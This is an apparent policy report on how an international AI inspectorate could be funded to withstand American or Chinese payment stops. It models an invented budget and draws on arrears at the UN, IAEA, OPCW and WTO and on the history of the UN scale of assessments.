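# Financing an international AI inspectorate so that it survives a payment stop by Washington or Beijing

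## What an AI inspectorate would cost and who would pay for it

An AI inspectorate, which does not yet exist, would be an international body that checks whether states and companies keep agreed limits on AI development. It is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set standards and might also monitor compliance.

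Governments are a long way from founding an AI inspectorate. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

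Paying for an inspectorate is awkward because the two states with the most to inspect are also the two largest economies. If it divided its costs by the United Nations scale, the United States and China would together owe a little over 40 percent of the budget. Either could then leave the inspections short of money by withholding its share while remaining a member.

### What inspectors would do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

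To enforce that, the draft would require member states to find existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and allow large clusters only in monitored facilities. The threshold for a large cluster is low, at anything above the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the hardware. They would also carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that a member suspects.

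Most of an inspectorate's cost is payroll and travel, and inspections lose much of their value if they stop even briefly. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would cross the limit of 10^24 operations in under two and a half days. A few weeks without inspectors would leave time for several forbidden runs, and it would be hard to reconstruct afterwards what the chips had computed. The draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on states' own satellites and intelligence services as a second line of defense, which the inspectorate does not pay for. This helps states with such services much more than the rest.

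### Owed money and cash

International bodies have three sources of income. Member states must pay assessed contributions under the organization's founding treaty, and a table called the scale of assessments sets each state's percentage. States and other donors may also give voluntary contributions, often for one purpose only. The third source is what the organization earns from fees, sales or investments.

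The funding mix varies widely among international organizations. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, puts the voluntary share at over 75 percent for the World Health Organization (WHO) and 95 percent for the International Organization for Migration. The International Organization for Standardization earns nearly a third of its revenue itself, mostly from royalties on the standards its members sell, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) earns about a fifth.

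A state that doesn't pay its assessed contribution risks losing its vote, its eligibility for smaller governing bodies or its membership, and even a court judgment against it, the lawyer Lucas Nunes writes in *Balancing Act* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). Stopping a voluntary contribution has no legal consequence. Nunes also cites a 2007 report by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which warned that voluntary funding can end abruptly and can distort an organization's priorities or even its mandate. Those are serious risks for an inspectorate whose job is to report unwelcome findings about its donors.

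Assessed contributions are compulsory, but an organization that relies on them can still run out of cash. If a member owes 66 million dollars on 1 January and pays in November, the accounts record the overdue contribution, known as arrears, as an asset, and the year balances by December. But in August the organization may have no money in the bank to pay salaries. It lacks liquidity, which is enough cash to cover this month's bills whatever members owe it. The United Nations and the IAEA have both had cash crises of this kind.

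Some members fall into arrears because they cannot pay. Others withhold, meaning they choose to pay late, in part or not at all. Withholding would cause most of an AI inspectorate's arrears, since Washington and Beijing could easily afford their contributions.

### Curl's cost estimates

Curl grouped 20 existing organizations by function and used their annual budgets to estimate what an AI body with each function might cost.

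| Function of the AI body | Curl's estimate, dollars a year | Bodies he discusses under that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | 5 million to 50 million | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Political coordination | 50 million to 500 million | British and American AI safety institutes |
| Enforcing standards | 50 million to 500 million | IAEA |
| Managing systemic risk and crises | 100 million to 1 billion | WHO |
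| Joint research | 1 billion to 10 billion | US National AI Research Resource |
| Sharing benefits | 1 billion to 10 billion | Gavi, the Global Fund |

An inspectorate belongs in the third row. The range spans a factor of ten, so it is a very rough estimate, and Curl calls existing budgets imperfect proxies. Giving inspectors continuous access to data centers might well raise the cost towards the top of the range or past it, while reliable monitoring inside the chips would lower it.

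Curl notes that the big technology companies were already planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers in 2024. Even the top figure for an inspectorate, 500 million a year, is a fraction of one percent of that. He also doubts that money is the main obstacle to an enforcement body. The supply chain for AI hardware runs through the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and he asks why those countries would defer to an international agency when they can write export controls themselves. That is a good argument about whether anyone will found an inspectorate, but it has less force once one exists, because by then the members have accepted the inspections and still have to pay every year.

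### His five principles

Curl's first principle is that members' contributions should match what they get out of the body. The International Maritime Organization charges by the tonnage of a state's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by its share of trade. Charging by chips or computing power would make an AI inspectorate more vulnerable to a payment stop, because even more of its budget would come from the United States and China. Curl also recommends a cap on any one member's share, which would prevent this.

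The second asks for flexibility towards members who can't pay and penalties for those who refuse. His example of flexibility is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which suspended Greece's fees during the debt crisis of 2011 and kept it as a member. For penalties he points to the United Nations, which took away Lebanon's vote in 2023, and to the ITU, which pauses benefits. An AI body could cut off access to its reports, model evaluations or emergency help. Greece and Lebanon were in deep financial trouble, so neither case shows much about how a rich state would respond.

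Third, the body should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution. Curl recalls that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money, and he expects almost any important decision by an AI body to upset either Washington or Beijing. The principle is sound but too weak for an inspectorate, because a body funded entirely by assessed contributions would satisfy it and could still run out of money if its two largest members withheld theirs.

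The fourth concerns conditional gifts. Curl borrows rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas that would require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any one donor's share of a program, and specify in advance which conditions are acceptable.

The last option is self-funding. Curl suggests that an enforcement body charge for compulsory audits, and estimates that about 45 companies paying some 200,000 dollars each would bring in roughly 10 million dollars a year. That would be a fifth of the smallest enforcement budget in his table and a fiftieth of the largest. The income would also depend on member states passing laws that require their companies to buy the audits, and a government willing to stop its own payments could presumably let such a law lapse too.

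### What the proposals provide for

Curl complained that proposals for AI organizations often neglect funding. The draft by Scher and colleagues does include a budget clause, but it would make the regular budget depend entirely on the United States and China at first. Assessed contributions from the members of an Executive Council would fund that budget, and the Council would initially consist of those two countries. They would set the scale of contributions between them and adopt the budget by consensus, so either could block it by declining to agree, without having to withhold payment. The Council could admit more members later, but only if both founders consent.

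There is a case for this design, because the drafters want the formal powers to match the real ones, and a treaty to halt superintelligence would probably collapse anyway if either of the two leading AI powers abandoned it. On that view, there is no point in protecting the inspectorate's payroll against an American or Chinese walkout.

States often stop paying without leaving, so a payment stop does not necessarily mean withdrawal. In 2025, as Nunes notes, the United States held back money for the UN Human Rights Council that formed part of the UN's regular budget, while remaining a member of the UN. A payment stop can come from a quarrel over something else, or from a legislature that fails to pass a budget. In those cases the limits on AI still bind everyone and the other members still want to know whether they are being followed, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors are still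 working.

Other proposals are less detailed about funding. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues for a treaty body that would monitor compliance on the model of the IAEA. He proposes that advanced member states pay into a fund for technology transfer, but does not discuss who would cover the body's running costs.

An organization with the name Huang uses now exists, at least on paper. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), an announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that mentions neither inspections nor funding. Eight more countries joined soon after, and WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to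 *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standardization project in China. The members are mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, so if WAICO took up inspections, it would probably depend heavily on China for money.

### An example inspectorate

To compare ways of financing such a body, this report uses an invented organization, the Example inspectorate. It spends 300 million dollars a year, a little above the middle of Curl's range for enforcement, spread evenly at 25 million a month. Core inspection work takes 200 million, which pays for inspectors, their travel and equipment, and the analysts who read the monitoring data. The other 100 million pays for everything else, from meetings of member states to training. The United States owes 22 percent, or 66 million, and China 20 percent, or 60 million, close to their shares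 at the United Nations.

In the starting case, the organization has no reserve, no income of its own and no power to borrow. Every other member pays in full on 1 January, which is optimistic, since real members often pay months late. Prices stay flat and nobody makes up the missing money. The United States and China remain members and continue to admit inspectors. This last assumption matters because financial rules cannot give inspectors access to a data center that a government has closed to them.

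If both the United States and China pay nothing, the inspectorate receives 174 million dollars, which lasts until about 30 July at 25 million a month. If only the United States stops paying, the money lasts until around 12 October, and if only China stops, it lasts about a week longer.

Management would act before July, and could cut everything except core work, which costs about 16.7 million a month. With one large payer missing, income would be at least 234 million, enough to cover the year's core costs of 200 million. If both were missing, core work would stop in mid-November, 26 million short, even if the cuts took effect on the first day of the year. If management waited until the end of March to cut, hoping the money would arrive, the gap would grow to 51 million and core work would stop in late September.

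The test for any design is whether core inspection work is still paid for after one, two and five years without American and Chinese money. One year is roughly what a blocked budget can cost, two years is the life of a US Congress, and five outlasts a presidential term. The unprotected Example inspectorate fails at every point (figures in millions of dollars, added up from the start of the stop):

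| Length of the stop | Cash received | Cost of core work | Gap for core work | Gap for the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 174 | 200 | 26 | 126 |
| Two years | 348 | 400 | 52 | 252 |
| Five years | 870 | 1,000 | 130 | 630 |

The fourth column shows the minimum that a reserve, an endowment, a levy or other payers would have to supply if management cut all other spending at once and never restored it. The fifth shows the cost of continuing without cuts.

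If the inspectorate carried the core gap forward by keeping its inspectors working without pay each winter and settling the debt from the next January's contributions, its cash would run out earlier every year, in mid-November of the first year, late September of the second and early May of the fifth.

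## How the largest contributors have withheld money

The starting case for the Example inspectorate assumes that the United States and China both pay nothing. The United States has already more or less done this. From the start of 2025 until September 2026 it paid the United Nations very little of what it owed. In November 2026 the body that inspects chemical weapons announced a pause in its operations, largely because American money had not arrived. China pays its regular UN contribution late, in one year by almost ten months, but it has then paid in full.

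### Six ways of paying less

The mildest form of withholding is late payment. UN members are supposed to pay early each year, but China's full contribution for 2025 arrived on 29 October, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion* (2025). Until then the organization went without a fifth of its income.

A state can also pay only part of its bill. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that states have given up chemical weapons. By mid-October 2026 the United States had paid it about 20 percent of the year's contribution, according to a Washington Post story relayed by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026).

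Governments use deductions to target programs they dislike. *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post in August 2026, reports that Washington has kept back about 153.4 million dollars from the UN as "policy-based withholdings". This includes 10.6 million for the Human Rights Council and money for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The withholdings total less than 4 percent of the American debt as the UN counts it.

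A national legislature can cap what its country pays. In 1994 Congress limited American payments to 25 percent of the UN's peacekeeping costs, but the current scale sets the American share at 26.15 percent. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, attributes the build-up of peacekeeping arrears to this gap, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). At today's rates, though, the gap is only about 59 million dollars a year in a budget of 5.1 billion, far too little to explain how fast the debt has grown lately.

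A state can stop paying entirely and remain a member. Withdrawal also ends its obligation to pay in future years. In January 2026 Donald Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organizations, and the United States has also left the WHO and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency.

The Example inspectorate would feel these very differently:

| What the state does | What the Example inspectorate loses |
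|---|---|
| China pays on 29 October | Nothing by December, but 60 million dollars arrives ten months late |
| The United States pays 20 percent of its bill | 53 million a year |
| The United States deducts its share of work it dislikes | 2.2 million for every 10 million of such work |
| American law caps payments as it does for peacekeeping | About 3 million a year |
| The United States stops paying | 66 million a year, which it still owes |
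| The United States withdraws | 66 million a year, with no debt to collect |

The dangerous cases for an inspectorate's payroll are a full stop in payments, a contributor's withdrawal, and a large payment that arrives too late. Deductions and caps get a lot of attention because governments announce them and argue for them, but they are a nuisance that the inspectorate can budget around.

### The United Nations

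The UN entered 2025 with $760 million in unpaid contributions to its regular budget. It had to borrow from its reserves to meet the September payroll, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* by the financial controller Jose Navarro (2026). In October, Secretary-General António Guterres asked peacekeeping missions to cut spending by 15 percent and send home a quarter of their troops and police.

By 1 December, 145 of the UN's 193 members had paid in full. The United States and Russia had not, and arrears stood at nearly 1.6 billion dollars. Guterres told the UN's budget committee that the empty posts did not reflect anybody's priorities. They were empty because people had left and the organization had no money to replace them. An inspectorate that shrank this way would first lose the staff who could find other jobs fastest, probably including its experts on AI chips.

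The UN's budget chief later told delegates that the organization had nearly run out of cash that December. At the end of the year, member states owed it a record 1.57 billion dollars. According to Navarro, UN officials attribute around 95 percent of the regular-budget arrears to the United States, or about 1.5 billion. The bill for 2026 raised the American debt to roughly 2.2 billion. On 1 January 2026 the UN abolished some 2,900 posts, and its regular budget for the year was about 7 percent smaller than the previous one. Early in 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

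In May Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, told the budget committee that the UN's cash would cover legal obligations such as salaries, contracts and leases only until the middle of August (United Nations, *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, 2026). By 30 April the UN had collected 51.4 percent of the year's assessments and 106 members had paid in full, the best result for that date in 20 years. Some members had even paid before their bills arrived. There was still a shortage because the United States owed 2.04 billion dollars on the regular budget and China 429 million. Japan owed the third-largest amount, 152 million. Prompt payment by other members can't make up for missing payments from two countries that are together responsible for 42 percent of assessments.

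On 4 August the State Department notified Congress that it would pay 725 million dollars towards the UN's regular budget. Ronny Patz, a UN finance expert at the German think tank IDOS, told Reuters that a big payment would get the UN through the year, though still with "zero reserves". Without one, he expected the UN to have trouble paying salaries in the last two or three months of the year.

In September 2026 the United States paid the UN 827 million dollars, including 102 million for peacekeeping. The other 725 million was roughly one year's bill, since the US share of the UN's 2026 assessment was 22 percent of about 3.3 billion dollars. The payment came some 20 months after the 2025 bill fell due and left the rest of the US debt unpaid.

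The United States still owed the UN 4.26 billion dollars on 30 September, Legis1 reports, of which 1.31 billion was for the regular budget and 2.95 billion for peacekeeping. The total had fallen by only about 30 million since April, despite a payment of 827 million, presumably because a new peacekeeping year began on 1 July and brought new bills. Washington disputes the UN's figures, puts the total much lower and points to payments it has made.

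### China's late payments

China's record at the UN is different. It paid its 2025 contribution in full in late October. On 18 August 2026 it was not yet on the list of fully paid members, but by early October it had cleared its regular-budget debt, Navarro reports for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In April 2026 it also owed 870 million dollars for peacekeeping.

Human Rights Watch blames the UN's cash crisis mostly on American withholding and on China "paying very late". It is fair to name both, but a reserve can only bridge the late payments. It can cover the gap until a Chinese payment arrives in October and then be refilled from that payment, whereas an American contribution that never comes would leave it depleted.

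Late payment does more harm than the accounts show when another large contributor hasn't paid either. In the summer of 2026 the UN was waiting for money from both the United States and China. If China had paid in January, its $429 million would have covered about six weeks of the UN's regular spending and moved the August deadline to late September.

### The nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has about 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year. The United States and China together pay 45 percent of its budget, a slightly larger share than they would owe the Example inspectorate.

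The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run short of money more than once. In September 2023 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the governing board that members owed more than 200 million euros and that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*, 44 percent of the members were in arrears, including the major donors. Grossi knew of only one earlier episode like it, in 1995. He thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. The inspectors' pay thus depended on a favor from the agency's largest contributor, which is awkward for a body meant to be impartial.

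The agency stayed open, but in November 2025 Grossi reported another serious cash shortage. The *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) stressed that every EU state had paid in full. By the time the board's budget committee considered the 2025 accounts, 124.2 million euros was outstanding, nearly a third of the year's assessment. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase unprecedented.

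The same statement praised the agency for using 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, more than in 2024. The IAEA therefore carried on almost as planned with a large part of its income missing, probably by running down its cash. That would explain why Grossi announced in June 2026 that it could cover operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

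The inspectors kept working after mid-August. They inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant in Iran from 12 to 15 September (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). In November the agency said it was fully prepared to resume its other work in Iran at short notice. It is not clear which payments kept the agency running past August, or how much it cut to get there. On 9 September the crisis was still going on, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* in The Korea Times, by John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA. The article adds that both Washington and Beijing have increasingly failed to pay on time.

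War, rather than the shortages, caused the most visible drop in inspections, in Iran. The agency stopped all its field verification there in February 2026 because of the fighting and returned to Bushehr around the start of June, according to Grossi's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Carlson and Tilemann write that financial uncertainty forces the agency to reschedule some activities and drop others, but they give no examples. On this evidence the IAEA has protected its inspections from the shortages fairly well, but outsiders cannot tell what it gave up to do so.

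### The chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW has fared worse. Its budget of 83 million euros (about 91 million dollars) is much smaller than the IAEA's, and it has less other work to cut before it must cut inspections. In July 2026 its independent financial advisers called its position "precarious" and warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections from mid-August, which it had never had to do.

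In late September, 19 experts, including Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons at George Mason University, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They wrote that the United States owed the OPCW 17 million dollars for 2026, about a fifth of a budget it had voted for the year before (letter in Erath 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*).

On 23 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the budget was missing. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that she had already written to staff that operational activities would pause in December. If Washington still owed the 17 million dollars it owed in September, that debt made up about three-quarters of the gap.

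The pause comes at a bad time for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) describes how the new Syrian government began to clear up Bashar al-Assad's chemical weapons program after he fell in December 2024. In May 2026 OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of weapons from Assad's rule, and in August they began to supervise their destruction. By late September just over half had been destroyed. Dallafior's warning also covers this work, so Syria may have to wait for the rest to be destroyed.

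The OPCW case is the clearest recent example of a payment stop affecting inspections. One large contributor's debt, smaller than the price of many office buildings, was enough. The OPCW is also a closer comparison than the UN for an AI inspectorate that does little besides inspecting, because the UN could abolish 2,900 posts in New York and elsewhere before it had to cancel a field mission.

### The World Trade Organization

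The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no inspectors, but it shows how a large contributor can go in and out of arrears. The United States was more than a year behind in 2025, paid enough before the end of the year to come off the WTO's list of late payers, and was back on the list by March 2026. At the end of December it owed 23.09 million Swiss francs, about 11 percent of the WTO's annual budget, according to confidential documents cited in *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

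The WTO responded by planning to spend 183.4 million francs instead of the 204.9 million its members had approved. The cut of 21.5 million, nearly equal to the American debt, meant a hiring freeze, 39 fewer short-term positions and more low-paid interns. Because the secretariat couldn't tell when or whether the money would come, it had to budget as if it wouldn't.

### What Washington and Beijing wanted

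American motives for withholding money vary by institution. The United States left the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-Israel bias and withheld the money that would have gone to it. It wanted the UN as a whole to be smaller, and its mission in New York welcomed a 2026 budget that cut nearly 2,600 posts. Even after that budget passed, most of the American money did not arrive until September. The State Department did not immediately tell Reuters why it was paying then. At the WTO, the dispute is over the institution's importance. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in March 2026 that the WTO would play only a limited role in global trade policy from then on.

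None of this explains the OPCW's case. Washington had voted for the agency's budget. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reported limits on American funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself had identified as directly advancing US national security. The OPCW may be one of the two. Erath, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thinks the OPCW was affected by a general skepticism about international organizations.

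If he is right, an AI inspectorate could not protect itself by being useful to the United States or by avoiding offense. Nor could it end an unexplained stop by giving way, since nobody would have asked it for anything. Navarro argues that a government with a complaint should name it, list what it is withholding and negotiate.

Beijing's motives are harder to read. Carlson and Tilemann describe both governments' payment delays as bullying and worry that they give the two undue influence over the IAEA's program. In the mid-2026 peacekeeping budget talks, China, with Russian support, tried to cut many human rights posts while it had not yet paid its regular contribution in full. European, Latin American and other delegations saved most of the posts. Human Rights Watch reports both the proposed cuts and the late payments, but it does not claim that China delayed payment to get the cuts. Outsiders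 could not distinguish such pressure from a habit of paying late, which costs China nothing and leaves the UN uncertain.

### The stop to plan for

In 2026 the UN and the IAEA both expected their cash to last until mid-August, and the OPCW's advisers expected the first inspections to be cancelled at the same time. The Example inspectorate runs out of cash around 30 July if neither large contributor pays, which is close to these forecasts. The real organisations lasted longer than forecast because they received some money and cut spending early.

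In the most realistic case for the Example inspectorate, the United States stops paying and China pays on 29 October. At full spending, the money still runs out on 30 July, and the inspectorate has 74 million dollars in unpaid bills by the time China's 60 million arrives. If management cuts everything except core work on 1 January, the 174 million from other members lasts until mid-November, after China has paid, and the year ends with 34 million left. If management waits until the end of March to make the cuts, the money runs out in late September and the inspectors go a month without pay because the inspectorate is about 16 million short.

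In January, the inspectorate's managers would not know which of these years they were in. If China had paid every autumn until then, they might reasonably wait, since cutting at once would mean giving up $100 million of other work over a payment stop that might never happen.

China has not stopped paying completely in any of these cases, but it might do so with an AI inspectorate. If the United States paid nothing, China would supply a quarter of the income of a body that inspects Chinese data centers, while its main rival got the same inspections for free. Beijing could easily decide not to pay until Washington did.

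The length of the stop matters as much as the number of payers. The American stop at the UN lasted about 20 months and ended when Washington paid for one year. If a stop followed the same pattern, the Example inspectorate would receive 66 million dollars in September of the second year and still be waiting for the other 66 million. A reserve that covers only one year of missed payments would have run out long before then.

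## Setting each state's share and a ceiling on it

The harm from a payment stop depends mainly on how much the state owed. Core work takes two-thirds of the Example inspectorate's budget, so if the United States and China together owed a third or less, the other members could keep paying the inspectors for as long as the stop lasted. The UN scale charges the two countries 42 percent, but that figure comes from a formula, and a drafter could change almost any step of it.

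### From national income to a bill

The UN sets its scale of assessments every three years on the principle that members should pay according to their means. The Committee on Contributions, a body of experts, calculates the scale, and the General Assembly adopts it. The *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) describes the method in ten steps, which can be grouped into five operations.

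The UN scale of assessments starts with gross national income, the total income of a country's residents, converted into dollars at market exchange rates. The Committee on Contributions does the whole calculation twice, once with average income over three years and once over six, and averages the two results. For the 2025-2027 scale, it used income from 2020-2022 and 2017-2022. This method is a compromise reached in 2000 between states that wanted a short base period and states that wanted a long one. A long period favors fast-growing countries because it counts more of the years when they were poorer.

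For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, the committee then deducts an eighth of their foreign debt from each year's income, as if they were repaying it over eight years. This shifts less than one percentage point of the budget in total.

The allowance for low income matters far more. A country whose income per head is below the world average has its share cut by 80 percent of the percentage shortfall. In the committee's example, the world average is 5,000 dollars and the country's income is 1,000, so it is 80 percent below the average and its share falls by 64 percent. Countries above the average pay for these reductions in proportion to their incomes, except the United States, which the ceiling protects. In the latest scale, this added 7.9 percentage points to their combined share.

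Three limits then apply. Every member pays at least 0.001 percent, which was about 31,500 dollars in 2024. The least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent, and no state pays more than 22 percent. Without the 22 percent ceiling, the United States would pay 25.283 percent. The committee spreads the difference over nearly all the other members.

| Percent, 2025-2027 | Share of world income | After debt allowance | After low-income allowance | Final share |
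|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.930 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 4.576 | 5.416 | 5.692 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.106 |

The UN General Assembly adopted these shares on 24 December 2024 in *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). China's share rose above 20 percent for the first time (The Japan Times, 2024), and Japan's was a distant third. Japan pays about a quarter more than its share of world income, while the United States pays 12 percent less. So the countries in the middle already pay for both the poor members' discounts and the ceiling on the richest.

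An inspectorate with fewer members than the UN would have to recalculate the UN's percentages for its own members. The Cartagena Protocol on the safety of genetically modified organisms does this and keeps the UN's 22 percent ceiling (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025). Without a ceiling, a small membership would leave the largest contributors with much bigger shares. If only the ten largest UN contributors joined, the United States would owe 30 percent of the budget and China 28 percent.

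### How the American share fell

In 1946 the UN charged the United States 39.89 percent of its regular budget. The contributions committee had first proposed 49.89 percent, but Senator Arthur Vandenberg, one of the American delegates, argued it down. According to the Pew Research Center, the United States has always paid the maximum rate, so its share has changed with the ceiling. That share fell to 33.33 percent in 1954, 31.52 percent by the early 1970s and 25 percent in 1974.

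Other members disliked these cuts. According to a United Nations record of a 1972 budget debate, one delegate complained that the Assembly had lowered the largest contributor's share to 33.33 percent and then to 30, despite all the objections. During the same session, several delegations asked for the minimum payment to be cut from 0.04 to 0.02 percent, citing the cuts already made at the top. The 1974 scale included that reduction as well. It helped that East and West Germany had joined in 1973, because their contributions covered much of the American reduction.

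The UN made the last cut in an explicit trade for payment of American arrears. By the late 1990s the United States had been the UN's largest debtor for over a decade. In 1999 Congress passed a law, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, that offered 926 million dollars towards the arrears in three installments if the UN met certain conditions. These included a ceiling of 22 percent and a lower American share of peacekeeping, where Congress had already limited payments to 25 percent. In December 2000 the Assembly agreed to the 22 percent, and the media owner Ted Turner gave about 34 million dollars to cover the first year's gap. The UN didn't cut the peacekeeping share as far as the law demanded, but Congress relaxed that condition and released most of the money in 2001.

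The bargain settled old debts but did not secure later payments, as the American stop of 2025 showed. It also rewarded withholding, since Washington got a permanently lower bill in return for paying part of what it already owed. The UN could offer this because its ceiling is an ordinary Assembly decision that members can renegotiate. An inspectorate with a low ceiling written into its founding treaty would have no such concession to offer, but it would also be harder to blackmail.

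How much the ceiling costs other members depends on the American economy. The ceiling shifted 8.5 percentage points of the budget onto them in 2007-2009, 0.8 in 2016-2018 and 3.3 in the current scale. For the Example inspectorate, 3.3 points is about 10 million dollars a year.

### Palme's 10 percent

On 21 October 1985, at the UN's fortieth anniversary, the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme proposed cutting the ceiling on any one state's share of the UN budget from 25 percent to 10. He said more even contributions would better reflect the UN's role as "the instrument of all nations". The United States was running up arrears at the time, and Palme wanted the UN to depend less on it.

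James Paul, who later ran the Global Policy Forum, a New York group that monitored the UN, recalled the episode in iWitness News (2018). Several countries agreed with Palme, and the West German government told Washington it should either pay up or accept a lower share, but Washington refused to do either. A Bangladeshi diplomat remembers the Americans as very strongly opposed to the idea, according to Global Issues' *Is it Time to End Cheque Book Diplomacy at the UN?* (2018). The proposal lost its best-known advocate when Palme was murdered four months after the speech.

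In 1985 Congress used the Kassebaum-Solomon Amendment to demand votes on the UN budget in proportion to payments, and it withheld 79 million dollars to get them. The purpose was not to reduce the American share, according to *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation that supported the pressure. A country that claims influence because it pays a quarter of the budget has good reason to keep its share at a quarter. In December 1986 the General Assembly gave the largest contributors a greater say in how it spent the money, and Ronald Reagan promised to ask Congress to end the cuts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1987).

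Another weakness of Palme's plan was that a 10 percent ceiling would have raised everyone else's bill by at least a fifth, when some states were already unhappy. According to a United Nations record, Singapore's delegate, Kishore Mahbubani, protested in the month of Palme's speech that developing countries' shares were rising while those of most Western states stayed flat or fell.

Inter Press Service's *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations* argues for a limit of 10 to 12 percent and says "relatively modest increases" for other rich countries would make up the difference. That might have been nearly true in 1985. But China's share is now 20 percent, so the increases would be much larger. A ceiling of 10 percent would shift 22 points onto other states, compared with 12 if only the United States were above it.

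### The scale for 2028-2030

The Assembly is due to adopt the next scale in late 2027 and has asked the Committee on Contributions to review the method by that autumn. At its June 2025 session the committee left the method unchanged and put every element back on the agenda for June 2026, according to the United Nations page on its work.

China has the most at stake. Its share rose by nearly a third between the last two scales, from 15.254 to 20.004 percent, although its share of world income grew by only a tenth. The rest of the increase came from the low-income allowance. China's income per head rose above the world average in the three-year calculation, so in that calculation it lost its discount and began paying for other countries' discounts. It was still slightly below the average in the six-year calculation.

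The published steps imply that the three-year calculation gave China roughly 22 percent and the six-year one roughly 18. Next time, China could owe as much as the United States if its income per head is above the average in both calculations, or its share could fall back towards 18 percent if it is below the average in both. China is so close to the average that a change in the yuan's exchange rate might decide the outcome.

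The committee's members also disagree about the formula. Some want to cap each state's share at 20 or 30 percent above its share of world income, which would help countries like Japan. Others want any such protection to go to developing countries, including China. When the new UN scale raised China's bill at the WHO, Beijing resisted a further increase planned for all members, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

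Whether China's share is 22 or 18 percent makes little difference to how long the Example inspectorate could pay its staff. If both large contributors stopped paying, its money would last until about 22 July in the first case and about 6 August in the second. But a drafter who adopts the UN scale as it stands would have to reopen the question of shares every three years, when UN members in New York argue over the scale for other reasons.

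### Other ways to divide the bill

The simplest alternative is a flat percentage of national income. Mandeep Tiwana, of the civil society alliance CIVICUS, called this "simpler and fairer" in an interview with Inter Press Service. Without a ceiling, however, the two largest payers would together owe over 43 percent of the total, slightly more than now.

UN peacekeeping has a different formula because the five permanent members of the Security Council carry special responsibility for peace. They pay a surcharge that covers the discounts of poorer members. In 2026 the United States' share is 26.1 percent and China's is 23.8 percent, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024). Someone will probably propose a similar surcharge on the leading AI powers because they create the risk. The moral argument is reasonable, but the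 surcharge would leave about half the inspectorate's budget dependent on the United States and China.

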